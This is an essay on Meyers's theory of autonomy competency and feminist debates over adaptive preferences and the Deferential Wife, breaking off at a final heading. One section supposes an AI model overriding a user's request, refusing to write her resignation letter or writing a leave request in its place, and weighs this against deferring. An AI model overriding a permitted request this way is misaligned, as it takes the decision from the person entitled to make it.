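# Autonomy competency and AI assistants that strengthen people's reflective skills

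## Why a person's stated wishes may not settle what she wants

Autonomy, in moral philosophy, means governing one's own life by finding out what one really wants and acting on it. The philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers holds that this requires a competency, a set of learned skills that an oppressive upbringing can leave undeveloped. Her theory comes from feminist philosophy, where writers have argued for decades over whether a woman in a subordinate position can govern her own life. It is also relevant to anyone who must act on another person's stated wishes, such as a doctor or a social worker, and now to the AI assistants that people consult about their decisions.

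Meyers's *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989) opens with a puzzle that came up in a seminar on liberal feminism, in a passage quoted in Charles's dissertation, *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (2006). If women's professed desires come from their inferior position, satisfying those desires seems to give in to the injustice that warped them, but dismissing them also seems unjust because it disrespects the women. Meyers could not resolve the paradox, and concluded that she first had to understand why some human desires deserve to be taken more seriously than others.

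A person may say she wants one thing and really want another. It is dangerous to rely on this distinction, because anyone who claims to know what another person really wants has an excuse for ignoring what she says. Philosophers treat autonomy as a barrier against paternalism. Young children lack autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes, so adults may make decisions for them. Concluding that a grown woman's wish is not autonomous therefore weakens her protection against people who think they know better.

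### The Deferential Wife

Most of the debate concerns the Deferential Wife, a character the moral philosopher Thomas E. Hill Jr. invented in a 1973 essay. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love when he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She is happy, and she is glad and proud to live this way, but she does not serve him in order to be happy or to win concessions in return. She tends not to form her own interests, values and ideals, and she ranks any she does form below his.

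Hill's worry resembles Meyers's, though he approaches it through the idea of vice. In the reprinted *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (2012) writes that something about servility seems morally defective, yet if the submissive housewife sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

The Deferential Wife is a hard case only if she acts voluntarily. Many real women accept unequal marriages because the alternatives are worse, and Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, compares them to someone who hands over her purse to a mugger. The victim knows what she wants, and someone else is preventing her from having it. Garnett therefore stipulates that the Deferential Wife faces no violence and no ruinous divorce, and that she would choose deference even if she had better options. He admits that this is unrealistic, but he wants to separate the oppression a person faces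 from the oppression she has taken into her own values.

The usual explanation for such values is oppressive socialization, the upbringing and social pressure that prepare members of a group for a subordinate place, even without threats. The philosopher Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, yet regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". Though nobody forces her to, she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* offers one plausible reading, in which she has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's appearance measures her worth and now treats that norm as one of her own reasons.

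An adaptive preference is one shaped by bad or narrow options, and it often helps to keep those options in place. The political theorist Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them. For Elster, the change happens unconsciously and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have, unlike a change of mind after learning something new. Martha Nussbaum's examples involve lifelong habit. She describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her, and who thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot.

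These accounts sort the Deferential Wife differently. By Elster's standard, her preference is adaptive only if she once wanted something else and turned away from it without noticing. Habituation requires no earlier wish, so the preference of a woman who was brought up to serve and never wanted anything else can also count as adaptive. The philosopher David Enoch argues that adaptive preferences are deficient in autonomy when injustice is among their causes. Not every choice to follow a restrictive custom comes from adaptation. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that the practice severely limits their education and movement, but they also name benefits, including a reputation for propriety and a higher standing than other Muslim women. A woman's statement that she wishes to veil would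 not show whether she had weighed these limits and benefits.

### Two families of theory

According to procedural theories, including Meyers's, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how a person reaches or holds it, not on its content. She must have reflected on it in a suitable way, or be able to, and have made it her own. These theories are usually value-neutral, meaning that they put no limit on what an autonomous person may choose. A life of caring for relatives can be as autonomous as a career, and obedience to a religious tradition as autonomous as a break with it. Many feminists find this neutrality attractive because they do not want to replace the old ideal of the self-made man with another compulsory ideal. It also separates ruling oneself from ruling oneself rightly, since people can choose badly, or even immorally, and still be autonomous.

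Substantive theories add a condition about values. Strong versions hold that some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. The best-known statement of the motive is Natalie Stoljar's "feminist intuition" that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Meyers calls such theories "value-saturated" in a chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (Veltman and Piper 2014). On Susan Babbitt's view, as Meyers reads it, no woman can autonomously defer to her husband, and a member of a marginalised group with the talent for medical research cannot autonomously become a pharmacist instead. Weaker versions do not rule out particular choices but require a certain attitude towards oneself, such as self-respect or self-trust.

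A strong substantive theory implies that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy, as many readers want to conclude. But as Garnett points out, people can be mistaken about what matters and still run their own lives. A theorist who denies the wife's autonomy because her values are false therefore has to explain why holding false values is a failure of *self-government* and not some other kind of failure. Without that explanation, the theory is no longer about autonomy.

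### Why the Deferential Wife passes the endorsement tests

On the standard procedural view, autonomy depends on endorsement. The most influential source of this view is Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will and its freedom, which his readers have applied to autonomy in general. Frankfurt starts from the human ability to step back from one's own mind. A person notices a desire in herself and forms a higher-order desire about it, wanting or not wanting to be moved by it. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of what to do about it. She either identifies with the desire and gives it some place among her priorities, or treats it as an intruder and gives it none.

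Frankfurt gives the example of a father who loves his son and suddenly feels a desire to kill him. The desire is real, and firing a pistol would satisfy it. Yet the father has no reason to fire, not even a weak one that his love outweighs, because he rejects the desire and killing his son is not among his goals. Frankfurt calls an action free when a person does what he wants to do, and a will free when the desire that moves a person is the one he wants to be moved by. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. In his view, the stand a person takes now is what counts, regardless of where the desire came from.

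Marilyn Friedman, a feminist philosopher who defends a value-neutral theory of autonomy, holds that a choice is autonomous if it meets two conditions. The person's reflection on her own wants and values must be part of what causes the choice, and the choice must mirror wants or values that she has reaffirmed on reflection and that are important to her. The reflection need not be conscious or laborious, and emotion and imagination can be part of it.

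The Deferential Wife easily passes Frankfurt's test, which requires a person to accept the desires that move her. She wants to do as her husband wishes, and she is glad and proud to be moved by that want. Andrea Westlund remarks on how unambivalent she seems. She wouldn't even need to be proud to pass, since Frankfurt counts it as acceptance when someone consents to her desires "in weary resignation". Awkwardly, by this test, more thorough socialization produces more autonomy, because a wife whose upbringing worked completely passes, while one who obeys but hates her urge to obey fails.

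Friedman's test is harder to apply, because Hill does not say whether the wife has ever reflected on her role. If she hasn't, she fails. But her deference might, as Garnett points out, express settled ideas about the duties of a wife, and if she has considered and reaffirmed those ideas, she passes. Friedman accepts this kind of result. She holds that women who stay with abusive husbands out of religious or moral conviction can be choosing autonomously if the conviction is what they really care about. She adds that choices under such conditions are less reliable signs of a person's deeper concerns, and that a woman who commits herself to norms that devalue autonomy is less autonomous than one who rejects them.

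A person's endorsement of a desire may not settle whether it is autonomous, because oppression that can shape the desire can also shape the judgement that approves of it, and any further judgement approving of that one would be open to the same doubt. John Christman tries to avoid this problem by looking at how the desire developed. Roughly, he holds that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she attended to it, provided that she can reflect without distortion or self-deception. Benson replies with the example of a woman who has learned from childhood to measure her worth by men's reactions. She might come to know exactly how she learned this and see nothing wrong with it, because she judges her upbringing by the standards it gave her. As Charles notes, Christman concedes that on his theory people can autonomously desire subservient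 and demeaning lives.

Garnett argues that no adjustment of this sort will exclude the deferential wife. Modern theorists define the authentic self by a person's actual psychology, by what she endorses, values and would defend, rather than positing a metaphysical true self. But human psychology is so plastic that a person can come to endorse, value and defend almost any attitude, including deference. Endorsement tests do separate a person's own desires from passing compulsions, but the wife's desire to serve is not a passing compulsion. Her approval of it therefore settles little for someone who suspects that oppression produced the approval too.

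### Deferring and overriding

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks such as writing a letter or planning a move. Meyers's puzzle applies to these assistants because they mostly act on wishes that people report. Their training also pushes them toward granting those wishes as stated. Developers commonly have people rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what they approve of, and a person may well approve of an answer that gives her what she asked for. Meyers's book predates these systems, so applying the puzzle to them goes beyond what she wrote.

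Suppose that the Deferential Wife asks an assistant to write her letter of resignation, because her husband has taken a job in another city. There are two simple policies. Deferring means acting on the wish a person reports, without examining it: the assistant writes the letter. Overriding means acting on one's own judgement of a person's good against the wish she reports: the assistant refuses, or writes a request for leave in place of the resignation. (Deferring in this sense describes how someone else treats her wish, not her own submission to her husband.)

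An assistant that defers to her in effect carries out her husband's preferences, since hers are copies of his, and makes it a little easier for her subordination to continue. If it overrides her instead, it replaces her husband's judgement with its own or its developer's, and she is still not the one who decides.

To override a request, an assistant also needs to know things the request does not contain. To present the wife in his example as servile, Hill had to rule out that she was trading this concession for another, acting for her own happiness, or ranking interests of her own as high as her husband's. A woman who is moving because her husband moved last time would send an identical message, as would a woman who never liked her job. An assistant that treated all these women as victims of their upbringing would insult most of them, but if it always complied, it would never find out which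 of them it was helping.

Further questions might help tell these women apart, but a person's answers are only as reliable as her ability to work out what she wants. The Deferential Wife may sincerely report her husband's wishes again when asked for her own. Meyers therefore focused on the abilities a person uses to form a wish rather than on the wish itself. Her theory suggests strengthening those abilities as an alternative to obeying or overruling the wish.

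## Meyers's account of autonomy as a set of skills

When Meyers looked to theories of autonomy for help with her puzzle, she found them preoccupied with upbringing, and with how any of a person's traits, beliefs or wants can be her own if other people shape her so thoroughly. In her 1989 book, Meyers argues that theorists had turned a question about how people live into a question about free will. They assumed that an autonomous person must contain a free agent, some part of her that socialization never touched, and they recommended procedures for removing the rest. She calls such theories ontological because they make autonomy depend on whether such an agent exists.

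Meyers thinks people cannot uncover a core self by shedding the influence of their upbringing, because nobody can shed even most of it. She also thinks success would be disappointing. A core self that a person simply uncovers is complete before she finds it, so she can obey it but has no part in making it. For Meyers, the chance to shape oneself is a large part of what makes autonomy worth having. This objection is weaker against Frankfurt's account, in which a person already defines herself by taking a stand on her desires and making some of them her own.

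Meyers replaces the hidden core with an authentic self that changes. This self consists of the traits, values and commitments that emerge as a person reflects, decides and acts. She calls it an "evolving collocation of attributes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In a 1987 paper, she described autonomy in terms of the difference between doing what one wants and doing what one really wants. She clarified "really" in her 1989 theory, in which a person really wants something if the want is in harmony with the self she has developed by using certain skills.

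This looks circular, because a person consults her authentic self in order to decide well, yet that self comes from deciding well. The circle is harmless if the process takes years. Someone starts with what her upbringing gave her, uses what skill she has to question a piece of it, and acts on the result. The self she consults next time is then slightly more of her own making. The account still has difficulty with people whose upbringing was so one-sided that they never question its main assumptions, an objection that critics of Meyers have pressed hard.

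### Discovering, defining and directing oneself

Meyers divides autonomy into self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. Her example is a man called James, who overloads his schedule and so strengthens a tendency to be superficial. For James, self-discovery means noticing that he skims everything and that this bothers him. Self-definition means deciding what sort of person he would rather be, perhaps someone who knows a few subjects well. Self-direction means acting on that decision, for example by dropping most of his projects and going deeper into the others.

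Any of these steps can lead James back to another. After cutting his projects from twelve to three, he may find that he is bored and that he had mistaken his colleagues' disapproval for his own. He then has to give up either the new schedule or the new ideal. Choices also change the person who makes them. Someone who takes a job in a nursery will have to become more patient or look for other work, and if she becomes more patient, she will consult a slightly different self about her next decision. Meyers grants that some traits are hard to change, so James may try and fail. But she writes that autonomous people "cannot disclaim responsibility for their selves", so he can't excuse a trait by saying that he is just like that.

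Meyers calls the ability to do all this a competency and compares it with cooking and carpentry, where people also coordinate several skills for one purpose. Carpenters measure, saw and join to make things out of wood, and cooks chop, season and taste to make good, nourishing meals. The purpose of autonomy competency is to govern one's own life.

Autonomy resembles cooking in several ways. People learn both mostly from others, can be better or worse at them, and lose the skill if they stop practicing. A bad cook sometimes makes a good dinner, so a single dish is weak evidence of skill. Similarly, a wife's wish to follow her husband is weak evidence of how well she governs her life. The comparison fails when judging results, because anyone can taste the soup, but Meyers concedes that only the person herself can ultimately measure her autonomy.

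### The seven skills, and an eighth

Meyers treats her list of skills as tentative. The version she published in 2014 describes seven skills in general terms, without examples. The case of the wife who is about to resign because her husband has found a job in another city can illustrate them. She may be right to go, and the skills bear on how she decides.

Introspection makes a person sensitive to her own feelings and desires, and helps her interpret them and judge whether her picture of herself is accurate. The wife might notice that her stomach sinks whenever she opens the draft of her letter. She then has to work out whether this is grief at leaving her colleagues or ordinary nerves about a new town, and whether she can still believe that she doesn't much mind where she lives. Without introspection, she would sincerely say that she is content, but she might be wrong.

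Communication skills let a person benefit from what others perceive and know, and from their advice and support. A friend may have noticed that the wife comes home from work livelier than she leaves for it. Without these skills, the wife may keep the decision to herself, or ask everyone and adopt the view of whoever spoke last. Including these skills sets Meyers apart from those who picture the autonomous person as self-sufficient. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, goes further and uses autonomy competency as the basis for a model in which autonomy works through dialogue. She aims to answer the charge that an ethics centred on caring for others has no account of the carer's autonomy.

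Memory skills let a person recall relevant experience, her own or other people's, including experience she knows from novels and other art. The wife remembers that it took her two years to make friends after the last move, or that an aunt gave up a dental practice for a similar reason and never spoke of it cheerfully. Someone who cannot recall such things when she needs them has to make each decision without guidance from similar ones.

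Imagination supplies the options. Meyers describes it as trying out different conceptions of oneself and previewing courses of action, and she specifies that the options should be feasible. The wife could ask for a transfer, live apart from her husband during the week, follow him after a year, or go now and retrain. In *Gender in the Mirror* (2002), her book on cultural images of women, Meyers adds that a woman has to imagine viscerally what acting out an alternative would be like, because she can take up only a self-image in which she can invest emotionally. People whose imagination fails typically report that they had no choice.

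A person then needs analytical and reasoning skills to compare these possibilities. The wife may be giving herself two reasons for moving, that a good wife follows her husband and that he moved for her last time. Only the second concerns fairness between the couple, and fairness would support her staying if he had never moved for her. If she cannot separate the reasons, she cannot tell which one persuades her.

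Self-nurturing, perhaps the least expected skill on the list, covers the ability to keep one's physical and psychological balance after mistakes, to see one's pursuits as worthwhile overall, and to carry on after finding that one's life has taken a wrong direction. Suppose the wife discovers that she has resented the past ten years. If she cannot bear the discovery, she will stop examining her life or decide that she is a fool whose judgement deserves no trust, and either way her other skills will no longer be of use to her.

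Finally, volitional skills enable a person to resist pressure to conform and to hold on to her values and goals. The wife might know exactly what she wants, have excellent reasons for it, and still send the letter because her mother-in-law has already told the whole family that they are moving. Her self-knowledge doesn't make her autonomous, because she doesn't act on it.

The skills depend on one another, which is why Meyers speaks of a repertoire that is both well developed and well coordinated. A vivid imagination without reasoning produces daydreams, and someone with a strong will who lacks introspection can become tied to a goal she took over from her parents. An autonomous person must also apply the skills to her own life. Meyers imagines a woman who brings insight, creativity and tenacity to raising perfect children or writing great novels, by standards other people set. If this woman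 never considers whether the life expresses her own desires, needs and values, she may be acting admirably but not autonomously.

*Gender in the Mirror* adds an eighth entry, interpersonal skills, to almost the same list. These skills enable people to join forces against cultural norms and institutions that treat their priorities as sick or unimportant, leave them no respected way to describe themselves, or block what they want to do. The wife's difficulty may lie partly with her employer, who gives transfers only to managers. She cannot change that rule on her own, however well she reflects, but a campaign with other employees might.

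The 2014 list omits this skill without comment. The omission fits a worry Meyers raises in the same chapter. She thinks that social movements and people with power should bear the burden of fighting structural injustice, and she objects to theories that rate a woman's autonomy by her individual defiance of unjust norms. The ability to organise with others would still help a woman whose employer blocks what she wants. But if Meyers counted it as part of autonomy itself, she would come close to rating people as less autonomous because they are too tired or frightened to campaign.

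### Single decisions and whole lives

Episodic autonomy means using these skills to decide for oneself what to do in a particular situation. A person asks what she can do and what she really wants to do, and then she does it. Programmatic autonomy means using them to decide for oneself how to live, in matters such as work, family and lasting commitments. It requires a life plan. Meyers calls this "a comprehensive projection of intent", but she requires it to contain only one activity that the person consciously wants to pursue, one value she wants to advance, or one emotional bond she wants to sustain.

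Meyers argues that someone who handles every situation autonomously does not automatically have an autonomous life plan, implicit in the pattern of her choices. She consults her authentic self about each situation but never examines the pattern as a whole. She can be satisfied with each piece of her conduct and still decisively reject the pattern once she sees it.

Suppose a woman's father falls ill. She drives him to hospital on Thursday and cooks for him the next week, each time because she really wants to. She turns down a job abroad because he is worse that month. Six years later she sees that she has become his full-time carer, and that she would never have agreed to this if anyone had asked her at the start. None of her decisions was a mistake or a surrender to pressure, but she never considered how she wanted to live.

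The argument shows that good single decisions do not guarantee an autonomous life plan. Meyers cautiously concludes that nobody may presume people's life plans to be autonomous until those people have scrutinised them. Elsewhere in the 1989 book she gives a stricter definition, on which a life plan is nonautonomous if a person pursues it without assessing whether it matches her authentic self. By that definition, the carer who looks back after six years and finds that she would have chosen this life gladly was following a nonautonomous plan until then, because she had not yet assessed it. A reader who thinks that people can drift into the right life will accept the cautious conclusion but object to the definition.

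### Minimal, medial and full autonomy

Meyers treats autonomy as a matter of degree, since people can succeed with some questions and fail with others. One of her examples is an artist who is clinically insane. He has no control over much of his life, including many of his everyday activities, but he governs himself in his art. Meyers says such a life has a thread of autonomy running through it. She also uses the term "pockets of autonomy" for particular actions that are a person's own in a life that mostly isn't.

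Many cases fall between the artist and a person who directs her whole life. Programmatic autonomy can be narrow, covering one area or policy, or global, covering the basic direction of a life. A woman who had no say in whether to have a child, but who raises the child in a way that reflects her own values, has narrow programmatic autonomy.

Meyers names three levels of autonomy. Minimally autonomous people have some disposition to consult themselves and act on their own beliefs, but they use the skills awkwardly. Their self-examination is crude, their commitment to their own standards is shaky, and they tend to recoil from wants that seem abnormal, so their conduct expresses their authentic selves only roughly. They also lack an autonomous plan for their lives as a whole. Fully autonomous people have all the skills, well developed and well coordinated, along with many of what Meyers calls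 independent competencies, which are factual knowledge and practical abilities such as understanding a lease or being able to drive. A woman who has worked out that she wants to live alone needs some of these to do it. Medial autonomy is the wide range in between, where Meyers places most men and most women, with women nearer the bottom because of how they are brought up.

Meyers does not draw sharp lines between levels of autonomy. Other philosophers who accept that autonomy comes in degrees measure it differently. Friedman ties the degree to how sophisticated a person's reflection is, which depends on her socialization and education. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, holds that a person's autonomy rises and falls over her lifetime with her competence and her reflection in dialogue with others. Walsh also sets a threshold, which requires that a person be able to perceive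 options where they exist and connect them to her own life, values or goals. A wife who says she had no choice when she did have one may fall below this threshold because she lacks imagination.

Treating autonomy as a matter of degree helps with the puzzle Meyers began with, because we don't have to declare a person autonomous or not and then treat all her wishes alike. The artist's instructions about his paintings can deserve full respect even if someone else has to manage his money. But degrees of autonomy are hard to assess from outside. Meyers wrote in 2014 that when doctors or social workers have to decide quickly whether someone can run her own affairs, trying to gauge her overall proficiency would be "fanciful if not downright comical". She said the same of Frankfurt's, Christman's and Friedman's tests.

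### The integrated personality

Meyers admits that self-government is a vague purpose for a competency, so in 1989 she looks for something more definite that would support it. She concludes that autonomy competency works to secure an integrated personality. She argues that autonomous people act on reasons of their own and are not simply driven to behave one way or another. Someone who treats a consideration as a reason today but ignores it tomorrow in similar circumstances does not really have it as a reason. A fractured personality cannot sustain reasons, so a person lacks autonomy to the extent that she is fractured. People are also supposed to match their conduct to their selves, and a person whose traits and goals conflict has no clear self to match.

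Meyers describes a personality as made of characterological strands, which may be matters of style such as vivacity, virtues such as patience, vices such as arrogance, ways of thinking, firm principles, or commitments to a role, a career or other people. A personality can be integrated in Meyers's sense and still show different strands in different settings. An integrated person has a distinct character, adjusts to a wide range of circumstances without betraying herself, has reasons for what she does, and on the whole does not find her own traits alien. Meyers accepts that inner conflict happens and can help a person find out what she wants, but the aim is to resolve it.

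Meyers's example of failure is Jennifer, a loving mother and ruthless lawyer who cares deeply about her family's emotional needs but systematically ignores those of her subordinates. Meyers argues that if other people's feelings give Jennifer a reason to act at home, they should also give her one at the office. Because they don't, she is fragmented and therefore less autonomous.

### Walker's "career self"

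The moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker distrusts this kind of ideal. She finds the same picture of an individual's life, as "a self-consciously controlled career", in John Rawls's life plans, Bernard Williams's projects and Charles Taylor's idea of life as a quest. In this picture, a person binds her whole life together, keeps watch over it, and can account for it to others. Walker calls this person the career self, and argues that the ideal generalises from the position of middle-class men in modern Western societies, who could reasonably expect steady control over their future. She adds that several hundred years ago, the idea of an individually planned life would have made little sense to most people in the West.

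The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* lists people whom such a standard excludes. A mother coping with small children seldom knows how her afternoon will go, and a wife who fits herself around her husband's plan has no plan of her own. Even prosperous men stop meeting the standard as they grow old, because they can no longer count on their health.

Walker does not use Meyers as an example, but at least one feminist critic has applied Walker's argument to her. Meyers's autonomous person takes charge of the traits she is developing and needs a life plan she has scrutinised. The more of her life the plan covers, the more autonomous she is. The critic argues that this person is the career self without a job.

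The critic's charge is partly unfair. A life plan in Meyers's sense can consist of a lasting bond with one's children, and a mother who has thought about that bond and wants it can be programmatically autonomous even if her home is in complete chaos. Meyers also doesn't expect constant self-inspection. In 1989 she describes autonomy competency as working largely in the background, as a sensitivity to oneself and a readiness to deal with signs of discord. In 2014 she compares the skills to walking, since people who acquired them in a good upbringing need no theory of how they work and may be surprised to learn that they have them. In *Corporeal Selfhood, Self-Interpretation, and Narrative Selfhood*, Meyers argues that the body carries many of a person's goals, values and traits and so regulates her conduct automatically, as when friendly people are friendly without monitoring themselves.

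The remaining charge concerns Meyers's insistence that a person examine the direction of her life as a whole. Meyers also holds that most life plans presume that order is desirable. A cleaner whose shifts change every week can do little planning, so Meyers's scale would place her low. Walker would count that as evidence against the scale, because it favors a stability that only some people can have. Meyers can reply that the cleaner has a real complaint because her employer has taken away much of her control over her life, and that a scale on which she came out no worse off would hide this. The reply seems right about control but weaker about order. A person may look over her whole life, see that she has improvised it from start to finish, and want it that way, and nothing in Meyers's list of skills counts against her.

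The critic's deeper complaint is that self-government is a kind of domination, in which one part of a person makes laws for the others. If so, no adjustment to Meyers's theory will help, since a theory of autonomy without self-government would contradict itself. The critic therefore gives up on autonomy as an ideal for feminists.

### People with conflicting identities

The philosopher María Lugones raises a separate objection to the claim about integration. She asks whether she is a playful person. Her friends say she is, and among them she feels it. Her academic colleagues are sure she isn't, and among them she feels that too. She concludes that both are true, because she is a different self, not just playing a different role, in each of what she calls her "worlds". She argues that bicultural people can reason their way to an action in one setting that would be unthinkable for them in the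 other. On her view, Jennifer need not have an underlying self that ought to treat the family and the office alike. Lugones holds that people in power like to sort what is mixed into pure parts, and she sees the demand that Jennifer produce such a self as a form of control.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw describes a case in which a group of Black women sued for discrimination against them as Black women. The court refused to recognise such a class and told them to prove discrimination by either race or sex. It missed what Crenshaw calls intersectional identity, in which race, gender, class and other categories act on a person together, sometimes compounding one another's effects and sometimes dividing her against herself.

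In "Opposites Attract!" (2000), Meyers accepts that an intersectional identity can threaten autonomy. A person may lack self-knowledge because she is unaware of this identity, especially if it mostly brings her advantages. She may also have absorbed her groups' norms without reflection, so that other people have partly defined who she is. Meyers advises her to appraise candidly where she stands in society's hierarchies and to identify as much as she can of what she has absorbed as a result.

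Meyers sees the conflicts that turn up in the inventory as an opportunity. A daughter of immigrants, for example, may learn at home that a good daughter stays close and at school that a clever girl leaves. If she had learned only one of these rules, she might take it for a fact of nature. Because they conflict, she can see that some group taught her each one, and she can ask what she thinks of it.

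Meyers also loosens her requirement of unity. She compares the authentic self to a group of musicians improvising on a tune. They do not plan the performance and will never repeat it exactly, but anyone who knows their sound can recognise it. On her account, an authentic self may contain ambivalence and unresolved tensions. Integration is a direction to move in, and too much of it gets in the way of self-direction. *Being Yourself*, Metapsychology's review of the 2004 collection in which Meyers reprinted the paper, reports a similar change. Meyers describes five dimensions of the self (unitary, social, relational, divided and embodied), and the rational planner is only one of them. Jennifer could meet these standards if she has looked at both halves of her life and has a recognisable way of living with the difference.

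Zillmer (2008), in *The Unity of Identity*, defends the older ideal that the elements of a person's identity should be free of conflict, because conflict undermines autonomy and integrity. By contrast, *Life as an Adjunct*, a paper that draws on Friedman and Meyers, objects that traditional accounts locate the source of the conflict in an individual woman's mind and so make it a personal problem for her to solve, when its causes are structural.

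That objection also applies to the 2000 paper. Meyers recommends that people, privileged and oppressed alike, take responsibility for how they act out their intersectional identities. She recommends ambivalence about the experience of being a victim, because identifying with it completely may lead to paralyzing self-doubt, while denying it means losing knowledge that a person needs. Her critic asks why a person should identify with it at all. A woman has to know how others see her and which opportunities are closed to her, but this is knowledge about the world she lives in and need not become a trait that she accepts or rejects.

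The critic has a point about the classification, but the practical advice still holds, since a woman who knows which opportunities are closed to her can plan accordingly whether or not she counts that knowledge as part of herself. Philosophers also disagree more broadly about what oppression does to autonomy. Khader (2020) observes that they disagree even about the victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement. Meyers is among those who see this person as an exemplar of autonomy, while Marina Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires actual power over one's life, sees a central example of its loss. Both could be right about different things, since the activist may use her skills superbly and still have too little power to live as she chooses. But not everyone who needs such skills has had the chance to develop them. Taking stock of what one has absorbed requires introspection, memory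 and some ability to face bad news steadily, and a hierarchy that teaches people their place can also keep them from learning these skills.

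## How oppression weakens the skills

Because people learn autonomy skills mostly from other people, an upbringing can teach some skills and neglect others. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's edited volume, Meyers writes that good parents model the skills, give their children opportunities to use them, and prompt them to do so often.

Suppose two parents let their son choose between football and the piano, and when he wants to quit after a month, they ask him why. He gets practice in making his own decisions and finding reasons for them. They tell his sister to spend her Saturdays helping her grandmother, and they praise her for not making a fuss. She gets plenty of practice in noticing what her grandmother needs, but little in working out what she herself wants, and none in insisting on it. Her parents may love both children equally and not mean to hold her back.

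Keller argues that someone has to care enough about a child to teach her the skills, a point Meyers left undeveloped. If so, the damage can pass down through a family, because a mother who never learned to stand up to pressure cannot show her daughter how.

Good parents cannot guarantee that a child will develop the skills. Mark Piper, who co-edited the collection, points to stories and media images that teach girls to seek men's approval and to identify their "true" selves with how they look. Adults can also lose skills they stop using. A woman who had firm opinions when she married may, after twenty years of her husband making every large decision, find it hard to say which city she would prefer to live in.

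### Feminine and masculine upbringing

Meyers agrees with Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* that traditional feminine upbringing encourages narcissism and altruism and so threatens women's autonomy, but she denies that it destroys their autonomy. In 1989 she supported this with psychological research of the time, which described women as less secure about their abilities and worth than men, less prepared for life outside the home, and more easily influenced. She also cited studies and anecdotes about men who find it hard to discuss their feelings, which makes them less able to consult themselves and more distrustful of relationships.

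| Trait | Skill it damages | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women's lower self-esteem | Self-nurturing | She stops seeing her pursuits as worthwhile when something goes wrong |
| Women's lower self-confidence and openness to influence | Volitional, and through it interpersonal | She drops her goals under pressure, and is unlikely to join others in challenging a norm |
| Women's fear of success | Imagination | She dismisses an ambitious option before picturing it |
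| Women's dependence on a husband's plans | Imagination | She puts off picturing a future until she knows what he expects |
| Men's difficulty in discussing feelings | Introspection and communication | He misreads what he wants, and friends cannot correct him |

Charles matches self-esteem, confidence and men's reticence to skills by comparing these traits with Meyers's later list. The other two matches follow from Meyers's definition of imagination as previewing the courses one's life might take.

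Since both kinds of upbringing damage some skills, Meyers has to explain why she thinks the feminine kind does more harm. She gives four reasons:

- Traditional parents prepare boys for various public roles and for authority at home, but prepare girls for one narrow, subordinate role. Men therefore have more life plans to choose from.
- Men get more chances to combine autonomy skills with practical knowledge, which they need in order to carry out particular decisions.
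- Women have less independence of mind. They may know themselves better than men do, but concern about other people's opinions often keeps them from acting on what they know.
- Women are more self-effacing and less assertive, so they are more likely to back down.

Men's independence and assertiveness are weak reasons for ranking them above women in autonomy, because masculine upbringing has a matching defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the emotional perceptiveness that Western societies encourage in women is likely to help them discover themselves but hinder them in defining and directing themselves, and the opposite is likely for men. A man who firmly pursues the career his father picked, without noticing that it bores him, governs himself no better than a woman who knows her job bores her but stays in it. Meyers's ranking of men above women therefore depends mostly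 on men's wider choices and greater practice.

Charles objects that the four reasons closely match the traits that feminist critics call masculine, such as self-assertiveness, independence from outside guidance and indifference to social expectations. She takes this as evidence that a theory of autonomy must hold women to a masculine standard. But Meyers does not recommend raising girls as parents have traditionally raised boys, because the girls would lose self-knowledge. And if parents have encouraged assertiveness mainly in their sons, that doesn't show that their daughters have less use for it.

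### Skilled decisions within an unexamined role

Meyers concludes that men and women differ in how autonomous they are and in the areas of life where they use their skills. A woman raised to run a household may use reasoning, memory and tenacity all day as she stretches a budget, argues with a school, and works out whether a child is lying. If nobody ever prompted her to use these abilities to consider whether she wanted this life, she may have considerable episodic autonomy but very little programmatic autonomy.

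The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same pattern, in which an oppressive upbringing may reduce the number of life plans that girls consider viable yet leave their critical reasoning strong. Meyers also cites studies in which women were more likely than men to postpone career commitments until they knew whom they would marry and what he would want. Such a woman may choose sensibly among the jobs near her husband's office. An outsider who sees how capably she manages her life could easily assume that she chose it.

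In *Gender in the Mirror*, Meyers extends this argument from upbringing to the images that surround adults. She argues that Western culture ties womanhood so closely to motherhood that it distorts women's introspection. A woman notices her feelings in favour of having children and overlooks her doubts. The culture also weakens her imagination, because most images of childless women are unflattering. She may know that she could remain childless but be unable to picture herself content that way.

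Meyers finds signs of this in published interviews with women about having children. Some had always wanted children and others had always been against having them, and neither group had reconsidered as adults. Others kept postponing the decision without admitting that they were in effect deciding against motherhood. Meyers concedes that the interviews contain too little information to judge any individual woman. She contrasts these women with lesbian couples, who cannot drift into parenthood and often examine their motives carefully, and with women who wrote memoirs about their decision. One memoirist, a photographer who chose her career over children, came to see herself as a midwife to younger photographers' talent.

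The contrast makes the mechanism plausible, since the women who reflected most were those whose circumstances forced a choice or who set out to write about one. But Charles points out that Meyers treats an unexamined life plan as nonautonomous, so a woman who has wanted children since she was six, has them, and never feels any discord about it would not count as autonomous.

### How large the differences are

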